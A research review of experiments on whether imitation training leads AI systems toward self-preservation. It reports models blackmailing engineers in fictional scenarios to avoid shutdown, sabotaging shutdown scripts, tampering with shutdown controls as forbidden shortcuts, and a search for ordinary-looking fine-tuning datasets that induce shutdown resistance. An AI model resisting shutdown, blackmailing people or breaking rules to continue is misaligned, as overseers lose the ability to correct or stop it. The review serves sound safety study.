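The size of the effect follows from the formula of Brandfonbrener and colleagues. Suppose players disconnect the button in 1% of games, at the start, and are equally likely to get a high score in any game that the supervisor doesn't stop. With unlimited data, the clone behaves as follows:

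| How often the supervisor presses the button, if it is connected | How often the clone disconnects it when asked for a high score |
|---|---|
| 1% of games | 1.01% |
| 90% of games | 9% |
| 99% of games | 50% |

The argument therefore works if shutdown is rare and few players prevent it. If shutdown is nearly certain, most high-scoring players may have disconnected the button, in which case the clone copies them. The forum author warns that the argument probably fails if the supervisor needs two successive actions to stop the agent. A likely reason is that shutdown is almost certain after the first action, which puts the agent in the bottom row of the table.

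If no player ever disconnected the button, the clone never does either, and an agent cloned from ordinary gameplay is close to this case. A language model, however, may have learnt from many stories in which a machine disables its off switch, so resistance is no longer rare when its prompt resembles one of them.

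## What have experiments found about self-preservation after imitation training?

### Survival in River Raid

Cloned game agents do many of the things players do to keep a character alive. Pearce and Zhu's Counter-Strike agent sometimes moves behind cover to reload, and Baker and colleagues' Minecraft agent eats berries. The Doom clone of a cautious player died less often than the clone of a player who rushed into danger. In *Behaviourally Cloning River Raid Agents*, Diels and Kazmi (2020) checked whether clones also survive as long as the players they copy.

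River Raid is an Atari game from 1982 in which an aircraft flies up a river, shoots at enemy ships and picks up fuel. Diels and Kazmi recorded three demonstrators: a reinforcement learning agent that had stopped improving, a program that pressed buttons at random, and a person. They then trained small networks, without reward, to predict which of 18 button combinations came next from a short series of frames.

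They described each episode of play by its survival time and score, and used a statistical test to compare the clone with the original. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if both sets of episodes came from the same player.

| Demonstrator | Average length of a recorded episode | p-value for clone and original |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained by reinforcement learning | 14 seconds | 0.02 to 0.15 for six clones, trained on 50 to 2,000 episodes |
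| Random program | 17 seconds | 0.06 |
| Person | 35 seconds | practically 0 |

The average lengths follow from the numbers of frames and episodes, at 60 frames a second. A p-value above 0.05 means only that about a hundred episodes of each agent showed no clear difference between a clone and its original, which doesn't prove that the two match.

The random program ignores the screen, yet it lasted slightly longer than the agent trained for reward. Its clone also did not clearly differ from it in survival time or score. So a clone's survival time reflects how long its demonstrator lasted, whether or not the demonstrator was trying to stay alive.

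The clone of the person failed by every measure. It was trained on only about two and a half hours of play, and the person's average score more than doubled during the recording, so the person played rather differently in the early and late episodes. Diels and Kazmi also blame compounding error and the person's inconsistency. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether a clone with more data could learn to survive as people do.

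As with the Doom agent and its medical kits, even a perfect clone of a careful pilot would protect only the aircraft, not the network that flies it. If the recorded pilots had crashed on purpose to see the explosion, a good clone would crash too.

### Text about AI in the training data

Most experiments on an AI system's own survival use language models. Next-word prediction is also a form of imitation, and the training text describes many machines that resist being switched off. If models copy this behaviour, changing how that text portrays AI should change their answers.

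In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. One model learnt from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added artificial documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, which made up about 1% of the training text. One model's documents described AI systems behaving badly, and the other's described them behaving well in difficult situations.

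The researchers told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with two possible actions. In one question, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action after imitation training and before any further training.

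| Training text | Questions covered by the added documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

This is good evidence that imitated text affects such choices, but much weaker evidence that imitation produces a drive for self-preservation. A model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the 45% and 51% could come largely from models with no clear preference. The percentages also combine questions about avoiding shutdown with questions about deception, flattery and the pursuit of power.

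The model trained on little text about AI still chose the misaligned action in 22% to 31% of cases. It may have applied what it had learned about people, or some questions may have been hard for it. The questions describe the situation and offer the self-protective action, so the model didn't have to generate either.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same supervised fine-tuning, followed by the same direct preference optimisation. This second step goes beyond imitation because someone has to judge which of two answers is better, and the training makes that answer more likely and the other less likely. With an additional prompt to behave well, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. But the model trained on text about badly behaved AI now did better than the ordinary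 one, so the effect of bad examples didn't simply persist through the further training.

### Blackmail in fictional companies

In fictional scenarios, AI models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations: safety training had accidentally encouraged the behaviour, other training had generalised badly, or safety training had not covered such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learnt from its pretraining text. They favour the third.

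On this view, the model treats the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continues it the way such stories usually go. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits the explanation, because safety training had taught the model how Claude behaves, not how an AI with another name behaves. However, Claude Sonnet 4 had undergone reinforcement learning.

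A second experiment comes closer to imitation alone. Kutasov and colleagues started with a base model, which has had only initial, broad training on text. They trained it further on fictional stories about well-behaved AI and then on ordinary chat transcripts. They trained a comparison model on the transcripts but not the stories. The stories weren't about blackmail, yet they significantly reduced misaligned behaviour. A larger collection, which also included documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

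The 65% figure probably also comes from a base model fine-tuned only on chats. If so, a model can blackmail people to avoid shutdown without ever having received a reward, which would be the strongest evidence so far that imitation can produce self-preserving behaviour. However, earlier models trained with reward may have written the chats, and a model can continue a story about a threatened AI without any wish to survive.

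Anthropic went further in a post on X, quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, saying that the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. The experiment with the stories doesn't establish this, since good examples could correct the behaviour even if bad examples didn't cause it. Removing the suspected text is a more direct test. When Tice and colleagues did this with their much smaller models, misaligned choices became less common but didn't disappear.

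### Training on demonstrations of self-preservation

A model can also learn self-preservation from direct examples. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model that could already follow instructions, on single answers in favour of its own continued operation. In one example, the model is asked whether it is alive and answers that it isn't biologically alive, but that shutting it down would lose unfinished work and what it has learnt about its users.

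The researchers then tested the model in 36 new scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar events. Another model talked to it for up to eight turns, and a judge model scored the conversation from 1 to 10 for self-preserving arguments or actions. In one scenario, the fine-tuned model worked at a university help desk during a move to new accounts. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, but the model kept recommending that it stay available, and the judge gave the conversation a score of 8.

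So a model trained on single answers that demonstrate self-preservation can show the same behaviour in longer conversations in new settings, as the copying route predicts. The behaviour was strongest when the training answers explained at length why the model's continued operation mattered. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the answers without a personal stake also recommended keeping the model running, for practical reasons.

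A simpler experiment in the same study shows why the effect of adding a sentence to the training data can be hard to interpret. The researchers trained a model on maths solutions with the final answer in a box, then asked it about other subjects. It boxed 10.3% of those answers. When each training solution began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to 94.5%. But an irrelevant sentence, saying that the question came from a larger set of problems, raised it to 62.5%, so a good part of the effect did not come from stating the reason for the boxing.

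Kutasov and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tried to train the opposite behaviour. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declined to do something unethical in situations much like the test. Demonstrating the right action was not enough to make it reliable, as the average rate of misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values.

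### Ordinary data with unexpected effects

Models can start to resist shutdown in their answers even if nothing in the fine-tuning data mentions it. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, searched for datasets that look like ordinary training material but cause one of eight unrelated behaviours, including resisting shutdown and speaking as if from the nineteenth century.

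Each dataset contained about 150 questions and answers. In one search method, a program wrote descriptions of possible datasets, another model generated the data, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on each dataset. They scored its answers for the behaviour, kept the most successful descriptions and altered them slightly for the next round. The search also favoured datasets that looked natural and whose effect other models failed to predict. The researchers ended up with 6,575 datasets, at least 517 for each behaviour. Most had the same effect on five other models of different sizes.

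The fine-tuned model received no reward, but reward still influenced the result, because the search selected data by their effect on the model. A developer who collected 150 ordinary answers without such a search might see no effect. The result shows that such datasets exist and are not extremely rare, but not how often they arise by accident.

In one study, 21 machine-learning researchers predicted the side effects only slightly better than chance, with 63% of cases right compared with 50% for random guessing. The study's 64 datasets included 8 designed for each behaviour. About 43 of the 64 (67%) made the model resist shutdown more often, so at least 35 datasets designed for something else had this effect.

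Before fine-tuning, the model often answered questions about shutdown with disclaimers or standard refusals. Ye and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on ordinary answers made it readier to engage with these questions, and that some of its answers then counted as resistance. This explanation doesn't require a latent tendency to self-preservation that almost any training brings out. The threshold for counting a dataset as producing the behaviour was also low, requiring only a clear rise in the model's score above its starting level and at least three answers that showed it. Many of the rates were modest, and some effects disappeared when the researchers repeated the training.

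One could separate the two explanations by asking the same model about switching off something else, such as a printer or another company's chatbot. If fine-tuning made it equally likely to argue for keeping the printer on, its answers about its own shutdown would be weak evidence of self-preservation.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning may strengthen language models' stated preference for self-preservation. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) reports that an early questionnaire study by Perez and colleagues found that larger models expressed a stronger preference for keeping their goals. The study also found that models with more reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward depends on people's judgements of the model's answers, expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown.

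This trend suggests that reward can add to whatever preference imitation has produced, but it doesn't show how strong that preference was before reinforcement learning began, which is the question here. Stated preferences are also a weak measure of self-preservation. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* uses a test in which a model chooses between "keep" and "stop", and warns that choosing "keep" doesn't demonstrate a motive to survive.

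The wording of a prompt can affect a model's test score more than any likely difference between training methods. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) introduced InstrumentalEval to test whether models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) used this test on Qwen3-30B Instruct, adding a short text to the end of each prompt. The model showed instrumental behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown or copying itself, in 81.69% of cases when the text encouraged it and 2.82% when the text discouraged it. If two models trained differently also respond differently to the wording of a prompt, a gap between their scores may have little to do with what they would do unprompted.

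### Shutdown tests and unclear instructions

The best-known shutdown tests use recent commercial models. Schlatter and colleagues had models work through simple maths questions. Partway through, the models received a message that asking for the next question would run a shutdown script. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. Some models sabotaged the script at high rates.

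*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) notes that a follow-up analysis attributed much of this to ambiguous instructions. The models had been told to finish the questions and to expect a shutdown, and it wasn't clear which instruction took priority. In an online discussion, a researcher who had read many of one model's written thoughts reported that the model often took the shutdown notice for part of the puzzle. The researcher compared this to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game, and most players would assume they were supposed to get the key anyway.

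Another participant replied that this hardly matters, because a model that prevents shutdown so that it can finish its task is already reasoning as the instrumental argument predicts, and would do the same for almost any task. The first side answered that a model that stops resisting when told that shutdown takes priority is much less worrying than one with a lasting aim of its own. The two sides disagree more about how dangerous the behaviour is than about what caused it.

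*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading systems may resist shutdown in some situations, but questions how far this generalises. It suggests that most results for twelve of the tested models might well be evidence against widespread resistance.

The *Instrumental Choices* benchmark avoids some of the ambiguity. It has seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that usually breaks a stated rule. In one task, an agent has to finish some analyses before an operator retires the virtual machine on which it is working. It can ask for more time, or it can tamper with the shutdown controls. (Even here, only the agent's workplace is under threat, because the model itself doesn't depend on that machine.)

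Ten models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 attempts, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did it. The circumstances mattered a great deal:

| Circumstances | Shortcut taken |
|---|---|
| Forbidden, official procedure works | 4 of 210 attempts |
| Forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 of 210 |
| Allowed and useful | about 17 of 210 |
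| Allowed but useless | about 1 of 210 |

The models therefore took the shortcut mostly when it helped with the task, and rarely for its own sake. Emphasising how critical the task was did not change this. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues think this supports the idea that instrumental incentives partly cause the behaviour, but they found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users.

None of these tests can isolate the effect of imitation, because developers had also trained the models by reinforcement learning, much of it aimed at completing tasks. Rewarding a model for finishing tasks can teach it to get round whatever stops it. A cloned agent might instead have learnt from people who reported such obstacles and stopped working.

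### How the experiments compare

| System | Training | What was measured | Result | Bearing on imitation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River Raid clones (Diels and Kazmi) | Behaviour cloning from scratch | Survival time and score of the aircraft | Fairly close to both programs, far from the person | Clones copy how long a character survives |
| Four 6.9-billion-parameter models (Tice and colleagues) | Next-word prediction | Misaligned choices on many topics | 6% to 51%, depending on the text about AI | Imitated text shapes the choices, but some rates are close to guessing |
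| Claude base model (Kutasov and colleagues) | Next-word prediction, then documents and chats | Blackmail in fictional scenarios | 65% without the added documents, 19% with them | Probably the best sign that imitation can be enough for the behaviour |
| Qwen3.5-4B (de la Fuente and Conmy) | Existing model, fine-tuned on self-preserving answers | Self-preservation in 36 conversations | Strongest after training with explicit reasons | Demonstrated self-preservation carries over to new conversations |
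| Qwen3-1.7B (Ye and colleagues) | Existing model, fine-tuned on ordinary-looking answers | Answers that resist shutdown | More frequent after 67% of 64 selected datasets | Unclear, since the model may only have become readier to answer |
| Ten recent models (Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues) | Imitation and reinforcement learning | Shortcuts, most of them forbidden | 5.1% of attempts | None, because the effects of reward can't be separated |

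### The missing experiment

In all the language-model experiments, the training data could have included text about shutdown and about machines that resist it. The River Raid clones were not trained on text, but they had no way to affect their own operation. None of these experiments gives a purely cloned agent a warning that it is about to be shut down and a means of preventing it, where neither the warning nor the means appears in its recordings. Such a test would largely rule out copying, so if the agent resisted, this would suggest that it had inferred the need to do so from a learnt goal.

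A block-building game would be suitable. The agent would be trained from scratch on recordings of people who gather wood and sometimes pull levers to open doors. In the test, a blue lamp would light up beside the character, and ten seconds later a program would stop the network for the rest of the session unless the agent pulled a lever next to the lamp. This lever would be in the game but connected to the program that runs the agent, so the key press that opened doors in the recordings could keep the network running.

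An agent that has never seen the lamp can't know what it means, so we could learn nothing from its failure to pull the lever. The researchers would have to show it the consequences without showing it what to do. They could begin with short interruptions in which the lamp lights up, the network stops for a few seconds, and when it resumes, the sun has moved and no more wood has been gathered. On other occasions, the lever would move by itself and no interruption would follow. The agent would need a memory long enough to hold these events, which rules out most of the cloned agents built so far. It would also have to show, in a separate test, that it can act on this kind of observation, for instance to keep a door open.

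Pulling the lever once would not be enough, since players like pulling levers. The researchers would have to compare several versions of the test:

- If the lever visibly does nothing, an agent that wants to keep running should leave it alone, while one that pulls levers out of habit should pull it just as often.
- If the agent has already gathered all the wood it was asked for, an agent that protects itself only for the sake of the wood has no further reason to pull the lever.
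- If the character is safe in a locked room when the lamp lights up, fear of an attack on the character can't explain the response.

Researchers would need many runs, because cloned agents act partly at random. Suppose an agent pulls a useless lever in 5% of runs and a working one in 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 140 runs of each version. They should also train several networks from different random starting weights, since a single network might happen to pull levers unusually often.
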